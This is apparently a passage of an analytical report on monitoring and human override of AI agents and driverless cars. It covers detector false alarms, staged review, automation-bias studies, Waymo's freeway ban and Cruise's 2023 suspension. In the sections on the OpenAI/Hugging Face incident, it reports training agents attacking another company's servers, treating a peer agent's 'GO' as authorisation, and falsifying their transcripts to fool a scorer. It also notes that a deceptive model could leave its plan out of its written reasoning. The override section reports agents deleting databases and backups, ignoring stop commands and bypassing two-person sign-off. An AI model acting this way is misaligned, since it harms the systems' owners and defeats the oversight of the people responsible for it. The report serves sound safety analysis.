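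Finally, the people who run the system need planted test events to measure what it misses. They can't measure this from real alerts, because a harmful session that no detector flags looks like any other. If they insert 100 staged violations over a month and the system catches 90, its true detection rate for events of that kind is probably between about 83% and 94%. They should track each event until it is stopped and record how long that took. A staged violation on a Saturday night would have tested the part of OpenAI's system that failed in June. OpenAI plans automated probes to check regularly that its controls work, but it doesn't say whether these will also test the staff's response.

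### A million sessions a day

False alarms limit how many sessions a company can monitor closely. Suppose it runs a million agent sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

- harmful sessions flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- harmless sessions flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The detector is right about nearly all sessions, but only about 1% of its alerts are real. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the day's 1,010 alerts take 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven people. Most of them would see about one real case a day among a hundred alerts, and would probably get used to clicking "harmless".

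A better detector would help, but its false alarm rate would need to be a hundred times lower, at 0.001%, for even half of its alerts to be real. Engineers could instead raise the detector's threshold so that it flags fewer sessions, but it would then miss more of the 10 harmful ones.

Staged review is more practical. A cheap detector checks every session, a slower and more capable model rereads the flagged ones with more context, and a person sees only what remains. Suppose the second model passes on 95% of the harmful sessions it receives and 3% of the harmless ones:

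| Stage | Harmful sessions left | Harmless sessions left | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the cheap detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After the second model | 9.4 | 30 | 24% |

The staff now have about 39 sessions to read. Two people can do this in 13 hours of combined work, spending 20 minutes on each session. Nearly one alert in four is real, so the staff have a reason to stay attentive.

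With the extra stage, the company also misses about four harmful sessions a week, whereas the first detector alone would have missed fewer than one. The 3% figure may be optimistic, because the only harmless sessions the second model receives are those the first has already flagged as suspicious. Planted events should therefore go in at the start, so that they test every stage.

A harmful session can continue during review, so the company can match its response to the strength of the evidence. A pause causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so the first alert can trigger one automatically. That interrupts one harmless session in a thousand, perhaps for two minutes while the second model reads it. Closing a customer's account or cancelling a week-long experiment can wait for a person's review.

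Tripwires avoid much of the problem. A tripwire is a planted item, such as a fake password, that no legitimate task requires. If only one harmless session in a million touches it, it produces one false alarm a day. Tripwires catch only the agents that find them, so they can't replace the other detectors, but OpenAI plans to add some.

Companies can also monitor more closely where trouble is more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that worked longer on a problem were also more likely to join in. A company could use its most expensive monitor on long sessions with unsolved tasks and a cheaper one elsewhere.

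Harmful sessions were common enough in the July attack that false alarms don't explain why OpenAI missed it. METR found that about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part. If the total was 30,000, the detector above would have flagged 693 of those 700 and about 29 harmless sessions, so 96% of its alerts would have been correct. A much less accurate detector would have been good enough if somebody had run it on the test and acted on its alerts.

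### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch a plan before the agent carries it out. Many agents in this incident were frank in their reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but reasoned that it might still help with the goal. METR gives other examples of agents that recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

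Reading one agent's reasoning may not be enough, though. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. A monitor that saw only the first agent's session might have concluded that the agent had asked for permission and received it. To avoid this mistake, the monitor needs its own list of who may authorise which actions.

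The record may also be false. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained by cheating, so they worked on ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. In some, the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from what the agents changed. Companies should in any case store such logs where agents can't change them.

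OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. But a deceptive model could use the same methods, or leave its plan out of its written reasoning. Grading pressure during training, of the kind Anthropic disclosed, can make that omission more likely.

Close reading is also expensive. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing to investigate some 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages, or roughly $300 per transcript. That figure includes experiments, and the transcripts were extremely long, but no company could spend anything close to it on each of a million sessions a day. Even with this budget, METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

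Some monitors read a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while working, instead of its words. Such monitors can in principle detect an intention that the model never writes down. But engineers usually have to train them on examples of the behaviour they want to find, and check them again for each new model. A monitor of this kind may also return only a score, which gives a duty officer little information for deciding whether to stop an experiment. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

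Hugging Face couldn't see the agents' reasoning or internal activity, and it detected the intrusion from what they did to its systems. Actions are harder to interpret than a written plan, but a model has to act to do damage, and its actions are the only evidence a victim is likely to have.

### An ordinary failure of design

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation. But Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, describes it as a major operational failure of a familiar kind. He argues that security engineers have dealt with leaky sandboxes for more than 30 years. They therefore assume that something will eventually escape, and add further defences and monitoring for when it does. In his view, OpenAI took a model trained to find weaknesses, told it to be persistent, and put it in an environment wrongly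 believed to be isolated.

The detection record mostly supports Horatau. One team's observation didn't reach another, staff dismissed a real alert, and responders repaired a server without considering what the intruder would try next. None of these mistakes required advanced AI. The remedies are also familiar, and a company could adopt most of them without new research.

Speed may be the biggest difference from an ordinary intrusion. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A security team that reads Saturday's alerts on Monday might cope with a slow human intruder, but these agents had already taken credentials and private code by Monday 13 July. OpenAI had also trained the models it failed to contain, and found that they cheated and probed their environment more as training went on. If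 it had monitored those training runs more closely, it might have had warning before the test began.

Outsiders have examined only part of the incident. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and excluded the company's own investigation and planned fixes. METR therefore didn't check why staff let the test continue in June, or whether the new monitors would have caught the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. OpenAI could let an outside team run its new monitors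 on records from some of those cases, excluding any that its engineers had used to tune the monitors.

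## Human override of software agents

An alert is useful only if someone can still act on it, and software agents often leave little time. A coding agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include that case among the 695 incidents they collected from two public databases for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how an agent is set up, not only on the model inside it.

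### Approving, watching and reviewing

People oversee coding and office agents in three main ways. They approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards.

| Arrangement | What the person must know | Time to act | What they can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What this command will do on this system | As long as they like, because the agent waits | A refused action needs no undoing; an approved one may be permanent |
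| Watching and interrupting | What the agent is doing now and is about to do | From the first visible sign until the harm, sometimes seconds | Reversible actions; they can also prevent whatever the agent hasn't yet done |
| Reviewing afterwards | What a correct result looks like, and how the agent got there | Until somebody relies on the result | Reversible actions only, such as edits to a file with a saved earlier version |

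Only requiring approval before each action gives a person the chance to prevent every irreversible one, but the person has to understand each request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, but the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. To refuse that command, the user would have had to notice that it applied to the server.

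A human overseer must act quickly, and the stop mechanism must work. Wang and colleagues describe an agent built with the software OpenClaw that began mass-deleting emails from a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. As with the refund agent, typing a command was not as effective as cutting off the agent's access.

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards suits work that people can reverse, such as a draft or a proposed code change, but it is a poor control for deletions. Google's Antigravity agent was asked to clear one project's cache and deleted an entire drive partition. The command it used bypasses the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. Backups make a deletion reversible only if the agent can't reach them, as the Cursor case shows.

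Many people combine these arrangements. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also set limits before an agent starts and plan the work with it. Both practices let people make some decisions when they have time to think.

### How people oversee agents in practice

The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company analysed millions of interactions with its models, including sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. At that time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

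| Behaviour in Claude Code | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes.

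Anthropic attributes this to experienced users moving from approving actions to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Users who approve everything in advance also have more occasions to interrupt, since the agent no longer pauses to ask. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start to those who leave after ten.

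Human involvement also falls as tasks get harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic treats the percentages as upper bounds because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

A 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems found that people supervised them fairly closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 68% of those systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

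Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic first put the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. By June, almost half of active command-line users had also written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

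Reviewers who approve 97% of commands may still be careful, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 999, a rate of 99.9%. To judge reviewers, one needs to know what share of dangerous commands they refuse.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output against the available evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% even among the most experienced.

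In the largest recent test with agents, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that judges actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

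Having a person review the commands that the automated check allowed would have added very little. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused an even smaller share of these 116 than of the other dangerous commands, so the two checks had some of the same weaknesses.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and its testers weren't protecting their own code, which may matter a good deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four negative studies used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine positive ones used online workers with little stake in the outcome. A developer guarding a live database might well refuse more than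 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In a smaller experiment on finished code, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks missed. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they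 caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these defects and beginners 17%, though the two groups together had only 13 people. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. Dhanorkar's developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, but code with this kind of defect can still pass its tests.

Specialists outside software are also vulnerable to automation bias. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came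 from the three cases with faulty recommendations, it averaged about 28 points per case. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less worrying result. Medical experts examined tissue samples, gave their own estimates and then saw an AI system's advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and right advice corrected a mistaken one in 29. The 7% understates the risk from wrong advice, because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Still, the experts mostly kept to their own view, perhaps because they had committed to it first.

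Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that agents had proposed to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause, but they did not measure code quality directly, so reviewers may have been responding appropriately to improvements in the agents' code.

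### Blame without control

These results give some support to a harsher criticism, that human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. A company that couldn't justify letting an agent change customers' records on its own may feel able to use it if an employee approves each change. If that employee gets 300 requests a day and refuses none, the approvals provide very little protection, but the log will still name the employee as the approver of any bad change.

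*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's data, credits this argument to Ben Green, who in 2022 reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms. According to the commentary, Green argues that low-level oversight mainly produces compliance on paper and shifts blame to whoever clicked "confirm".

The criticism is strongest where the person couldn't have acted. *From model failure to system harm*, an article on AI in healthcare, reports the view that a clinician's presence isn't enough without knowledge, mental space, authority and a real opportunity to intervene. An employee on the fifty-first prompt of the day has the authority to refuse but probably not the mental space. It would be unfair to blame that employee for approving a command that about 95% of Anthropic's testers approved at the same stage. Someone watching the nine-second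 deletion would have had no real opportunity to intervene.

Telling people about automation bias doesn't seem to help much, given how the trained physicians performed, so the awareness that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires is unlikely to be enough.

Whether a weak check does net harm depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have used the agent anyway, an employee who catches one bad change in seven is better than nobody. If managers, customers or a regulator accepted the agent because of the employee's signature, the check has made things worse.

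### Giving people a job they can do

The main reply is that people fail at oversight largely because companies design the job badly. A company can start by asking employees to approve fewer, more consequential actions. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its API were irreversible. Suppose an office agent takes 1,000 actions a day. Approving all of them at 15 seconds each would take more than four hours. If eight are irreversible, reviewing only those for five minutes each would take 40 minutes.

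Someone still has to identify those eight correctly, and a missed one gets no human check. Software can judge the remaining actions, but it makes mistakes too. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, an earlier version of auto mode missed 17%. The company recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people consider a plan before agreeing to it. It doesn't show that they are good at spotting dangerous plans, since many users probably reject a plan because they wanted something else.

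Better information can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. Half of them saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings came from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The benefit would presumably shrink if the rating models made the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

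Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that they believed an AI system had taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure for each one they rejected made fewer rejections. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. For an irreversible action, though, letting an error through is usually much worse than delaying a harmless request. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, which is a reason not to choose only AI enthusiasts as reviewers.

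A company can require two people to approve irreversible actions. The benefit depends on how attentive each person is. If they work independently, two people who each catch 80% of dangerous requests will together catch 96%, but two who each catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, will together catch only about 25%. They will catch even fewer if the second person relaxes on seeing the first approval, so each should decide before learning the other's answer.

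The agent must also be unable to bypass the two-person approval rule. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. An Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for roughly 13 hours. The system that carries out the change should therefore require both approvals, and the agent should not have either approver's credentials. There seems to be little published evidence on how well two-person approval works for agents.

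A company can plant harmless fake requests among the real ones and tell reviewers afterwards which fakes they missed. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 28% of the hidden defects in a first round of tasks and 51% in a second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Some of that gain may have come from practice, and any extra alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one faultless task came in between.

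**Limits on workload.** The fall from 17% to 5% after 50 prompts is a reason to cap approvals per session, though a cap alone wouldn't help much when the starting figure is only 17%. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals from one person. The workload also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems with almost the same accuracy when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

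Anthropic argues that it is too early for laws to require a specific form of oversight, such as approval of every action, and that rules should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it sells agents that people trust more, and probably use more, when they run for longer without stopping. Its evidence on permission prompts still supports the conclusion. But a rule about effective intervention means little unless someone measures how well the intervention works.

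### Measuring an override

The most important measurements are the share of planted errors that people catch and the time they take to stop the agent. The company should test the employees who will do the job, with their usual tools and a normal workload, rather than the engineers who built the agent, who know too well what to look for. Reviewers' confidence is not a substitute for these measurements, as Dissanayake and colleagues' participants showed.

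The company tests its reviewers as it would a monitor, by planting dangerous requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers refuse. It should also count how many harmless requests they refuse, because a reviewer who refuses everything would score 100% on the dangerous ones. Planted requests should have no effect if a reviewer approves them. Anthropic ensured this in its own experiment by changing only the text that testers saw.

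The mix of planted errors has a large effect on the measured catch rate. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for the task. A company that plants only obvious errors will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. It should also plant errors that look like ordinary work, such as a correct delete command aimed at the wrong server, and report the results for each type separately.

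To measure the time to stop, a tester makes the agent misbehave in a copy of the real system and starts a clock at the first visible sign of trouble. The clock runs until the agent's last action, so the measured time includes how long a person takes to notice, decide and find the right control, and any delay before the stop takes effect. The slow results matter more than the average. If one drill in ten takes longer than four minutes, the company can't rely on stopping the agent to prevent harm it can do in three.

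A company can use these times to decide which arrangement suits each action. If staff typically need 90 seconds to stop an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds, watching the agent won't protect the database. The company has to require approval beforehand, keep backups that the agent can't reach, or withhold the power to delete instead. Staff who assist driverless cars remotely face a similar time limit.

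Testers can check after-the-fact review by planting defects in finished work and counting how many the reviewers find before anyone relies on the work. They should also have the staff restore a deleted file or reverse a change, since an action counts as reversible only if someone on duty knows how to reverse it.

Planted requests that arrive unannounced on an ordinary working day can reach grade 4 on the verification scale if the conditions are realistic. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or gives the agent new powers, and at intervals even if nothing changes, because reviewers' habits may drift. It should also decide in advance the lowest catch rate it will accept. If reviewers fall below that rate, the company should stop counting their approval as a safeguard until it has redesigned the job and tested it again.

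## Human override and suspension of service: Waymo's driverless cars

Stopping a software agent usually does little harm, but a car that stops in a freeway lane can be hit from behind. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs 4,488 driverless taxis. When one car is in trouble, Waymo's staff mostly help it reach a safe place instead of shutting it down. When a fault recurs, the company or a regulator can withdraw the whole fleet from the roads where it happens. California did this in November 2026, when it barred the cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets.

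### One car in trouble

A Waymo car that can't safely continue has to find a safe place to stop on its own. On a city street, it can often pull over to the kerb. On a freeway, it is usually best to leave at the next exit before stopping. If the car can't do that, a wide shoulder is the next choice, and a live lane is the last resort. Waymo fits backup steering, braking and computing so that a car can still reach a safe place after a part fails. A kill switch that only cut the power would prevent the car from doing this.

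When a car's software is uncertain about a situation, it can send a question to a remote assistant, such as whether a lane ahead is closed. The assistant looks through the car's cameras and answers, or proposes a path round an obstacle. The car still does the driving and can reject the advice. Waymo's staff don't steer or brake moving cars remotely, though the company has said that specially trained staff can move a stopped car forward at about 2 mph to clear the way. The restriction makes sense because a car at 65 mph travels about 24 feet in a quarter of a second, so even a short delay would make remote steering dangerous.

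People on the scene can also intervene. A passenger can ask the car to pull over. A police officer can phone Waymo and, once its staff have switched off the automated driving, get in and move the car. These methods work only if the car has stopped or will soon stop. On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

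### One assistant for 43 cars

In February 2026, Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The fleet has since grown by half, so today's ratio depends on how many assistants the company has added.

One assistant can serve 43 cars if the cars request help at different times. If each car sent one request an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, the 3,000 cars would keep 25 assistants busy. But if a power cut led 800 cars in one city to send a request every three minutes, those cars alone would need 133 assistants. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out many of the traffic lights. Waymo's cars could cross dark junctions, but some requested confirmation first, and the requests piled up. Cars stood waiting in the road, and Waymo suspended its service in the city.

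A quick answer can also be wrong. According to federal accident investigators, a Waymo car in Austin asked an assistant in January 2026 whether a school bus had its warning signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Automation bias could make such errors more likely if the car's question suggests an answer.

California tightened its rules for driverless cars in April 2026. Companies must now answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also send a company an electronic order to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. No more cars may enter until the incident ends, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles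 (DMV). The DMV issues permits for driverless cars and may restrict or suspend the permit of a company that breaks the order. The rules also set new standards for remote staff.

These limits are short enough for a fire in a city street, but too long to keep a car out of a closed freeway lane. At 65 mph, a car travels more than half a mile in 30 seconds and over two miles in two minutes. It has to recognise the closure itself, and remote staff can only help it get out. The 30-second limit also applies only to answering the call, so solving the problem may take longer.

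The two-minute order is at least easy to test. An official could close a quiet block one night without warning and check whether the cars leave. This test could reach grade 4 on the verification scale without forcing a moving car to stop in traffic.

### From the spring closures to the November ban

Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes long before November. Waymo described the spring incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

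| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times |
| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software on all its driverless cars; it begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
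| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls with NHTSA |

In May, the software had either failed to recognise the construction or given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update was meant to correct both problems and to slow a car that might be in a construction zone. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered construction zones. Passenger trips on freeways resumed first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

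The autumn figures come from recall documents summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The DMV based its order on two events in particular. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the attempt to pass the patrol cars came the next day (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

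The order became public on 17 November. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. Its city service continued, with more than half a million trips a week. The company can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

Both recalls appear to cover the whole fleet. A recall of driverless cars is usually a software update, which Waymo can install itself because it owns the cars. The recall over closed lanes has no final remedy yet, so for now the cars stay off freeways. The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6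 November, before it filed the recall.

### Who can stop the cars

| Who decides | What they can stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger | One ride | Asking the car to pull over |
| A California emergency official | Driverless cars in one area | An order to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |
| Waymo's Field Safety Committee | Waymo's freeway driving in any city | The restriction of 19 May |
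| The California DMV | Driverless operation under its permits | The freeway ban of 11 November |

In May, Waymo's committee acted the day after seven cars entered the closed lanes. In November, cars were still entering closed lanes three days after the incident with the patrol cars, and the regulator ordered the stop. Waymo may have been investigating in the meantime, but the November case is a good reason for someone outside the company to have the power to order a stop too.

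The DMV acted although nobody had been hurt. It judged the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept driving into places where people were working. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes a DMV spokesman as saying that this happened after "prior restrictions and corrective actions". A second series of such incidents after a fix suggests that the company hasn't understood the cause.

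Because the ban covers only one type of road, it disrupts passengers and Waymo much less than a full suspension would. A regulator can therefore justify it earlier and on weaker evidence. US bills on frontier models also take this graduated approach. The ban is also safe to carry out, because Waymo can remove freeways from its cars' routes without making any car brake in traffic. After an empty car met a flooded road in April, Waymo had already narrowed the conditions in which its cars may drive, through the recall covered by NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*.

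A partial suspension works only if the danger is confined to the roads it covers. City streets also have roadworks and police officers directing traffic, and the second November recall was about intersections. The DMV's boundary is still reasonable, mainly because a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph and less time to correct a mistake. But the DMV should check whether the same errors occur on city streets.

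### A good average and a particular failure

Waymo reports that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, based on its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

An average like this can hide a serious fault. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180. If one car then hit a road crew and killed three people, the total would rise to 181 and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81.9%, which Waymo could still report as 82%.

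The figure probably also comes mostly from city driving. Waymo opened freeways to passengers only in November 2025, and its cars stayed off them for about five weeks before the analysis ended. A low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of how a car behaves between traffic cones at freeway speed.

In its reply to the ban, Waymo emphasises that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. That is encouraging, but on the dates above, cars entered closed lanes only about two dozen times. Even if these entries were independent, 24 without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per entry. The true uncertainty is larger because several cars entered the same closures.

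The stronger argument for Waymo is that people who can't take a driverless taxi on the freeway may drive themselves or hire a human driver. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways too, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. Longer routes through city streets also bring cars closer to pedestrians and cyclists.

But nobody has shown that the 82% applies to freeways, and the ban delays those benefits only until Waymo corrects the fault. The risk also falls partly on road workers, who get no benefit from the ride and can do little to protect themselves from a car that drives through their cones. On balance, the DMV seems right to treat this fault as serious enough to keep Waymo's cars off freeways, even if the fleet is safer than human drivers overall.

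Waymo and the DMV also disagree about how common the fault is. Waymo has called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV calls them recurring. Both descriptions could fit 11 incidents in six weeks, depending on how many closures the cars met. If the cars had handled 50,000 closures correctly, the fault would be rare, though perhaps still too common. If they had handled only 500 correctly, they would have failed about once in 46 attempts.

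### What Waymo must show to resume

The DMV will lift the restriction once Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the company must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are designed to handle. The DMV will review the evidence before deciding, but it has given no timetable and has not publicly stated a maximum failure rate.

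A numerical standard would be demanding. If the fleet encountered 1,000 freeway closures a week and the DMV tolerated one wrong entry a year, the failure rate could be no higher than 1 in 52,000. Waymo would need about 156,000 closures without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, by the formula used earlier for clean trials of frontier models.

Nobody can stage that many closures on real roads, so most of the trials would have to be simulations. Simulations cover only the kinds of closure that engineers think to include, and Waymo's cars have already missed signs at ramps in Phoenix and driven between cones in the Bay Area. Freeway tests can reveal other failures, with a specialist at the wheel who can brake before the car reaches the workers. The DMV could also have someone outside Waymo design some of the closures, which would raise the evidence to grade 3.

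The DMV has reason to keep checking after the cars return. In November, NHTSA began examining whether a late-2025 software update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix. A regulator could first allow a few cars back on one freeway, then add more only if those cars handle a set number of closures correctly.

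### Cruise in 2023

Much of this evidence comes from the company under investigation. California's suspension of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, shows what can happen when a company's account is incomplete. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, as its software was designed to do after a crash to reach a safe state, and dragged her about 20 feet, making her injuries worse.

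The DMV said that Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the initial stop. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that Cruise staff had tried to show officials the full video, but a poor internet connection had interfered. The law firm also found that the staff hadn't pointed out the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, citing the danger and the misleading account. Cruise paused driverless operations nationwide two days later. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service.

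Cruise lost permission to run driverless cars anywhere in California, while Waymo has lost it only on freeways. The cases differ in other ways, including that a Cruise car had seriously injured someone. But a regulator can limit a suspension to the dangerous part of a service only if it knows which part is dangerous, and in 2023 the DMV no longer trusted Cruise to provide that information.

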